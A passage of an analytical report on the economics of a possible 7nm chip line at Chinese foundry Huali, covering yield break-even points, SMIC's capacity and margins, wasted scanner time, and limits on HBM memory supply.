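The Financial Times report gives the only public break-even point. According to Tsai and Li, the Ascend line first became profitable when its yield approached 40%. A Huali line at 30% might therefore lose money, but prices have changed since early 2025. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC was running at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and telling customers to expect "fairer pricing", meaning higher prices.

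A shortage of manufacturing capacity gives Huali a similar opportunity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. A designer that cannot get wafers from SMIC has no cheaper domestic option, so it may accept a poor yield from Huali.

The state is already pressing the main foundries to expand, and it can cover losses that customers will not. Patel and colleagues consider ASML's 1980-series scanners good enough for 7nm and probably finer processes, as long as someone can ignore or subsidise the lower throughput and yield. TechInsights thought China might keep developing N+3 for national pride even if it failed commercially.

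SMIC's accounts do not show whether 7nm is profitable. Its gross margin fell to 19.2% in the last quarter of 2025, from 22.6% a year earlier. SMIC blamed depreciation on new equipment, while the Chinese news site Sina put more of the blame on low 7nm yields, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026). Both could be true, because low yields leave a fab with less revenue to cover depreciation. Profit then more than doubled year on year in the third quarter of 2026. But the AI-related products that SMIC credited were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips (Ma, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, 2026), not the processors that need 7nm.

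#### Wasted wafers and machine time

Low yield wastes scanner time as well as money. At a 30% yield, 70% of the dies that Huali's scanners expose fail. On a line that processes 3,000 wafers per month with 40 exposures each, that is equivalent to wasting 84,000 exposures a month. A subsidy can pay for the wafers, but it can't buy an ASML scanner that the Dutch government refuses to license. Raising the yield from 30% to 55% would produce as many extra dies as adding 2,500 wafers of monthly capacity at a 30% yield, without another scanner.

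The scanners used for 7nm could also be making 28nm chips, which have a higher yield and established customers. If a 28nm wafer needs ten immersion exposures, a 7nm wafer takes as much scanner time as four 28nm wafers. Producing 3,000 wafers per month at 7nm would then reduce Huali's 28nm output by 12,000 wafers per month, close to a third of the capacity planned for the 2018 plant.

According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC gave a relatively small share of its advanced capacity to Ascend chips in 2025 because phone processors were better business. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a wafer of 137 mm² phone dies contains almost three times as much working silicon as a wafer of 600 mm² AI dies.

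Some of the waste is unavoidable, because engineers find the causes of defects by running wafers and studying the failures. They therefore have to start running the line while its yield is still poor. This justifies a line of a few thousand wafers per month better than it justifies a large factory, since engineers can find most of the same faults on a small line with far less waste.

The effect of a low yield also depends on the supply of memory. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make more Ascend dies in 2025 than Huawei could match with HBM, so extra good dies would add little. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Huali's yield would then limit the number of finished AI chips more directly than in the line's first year.
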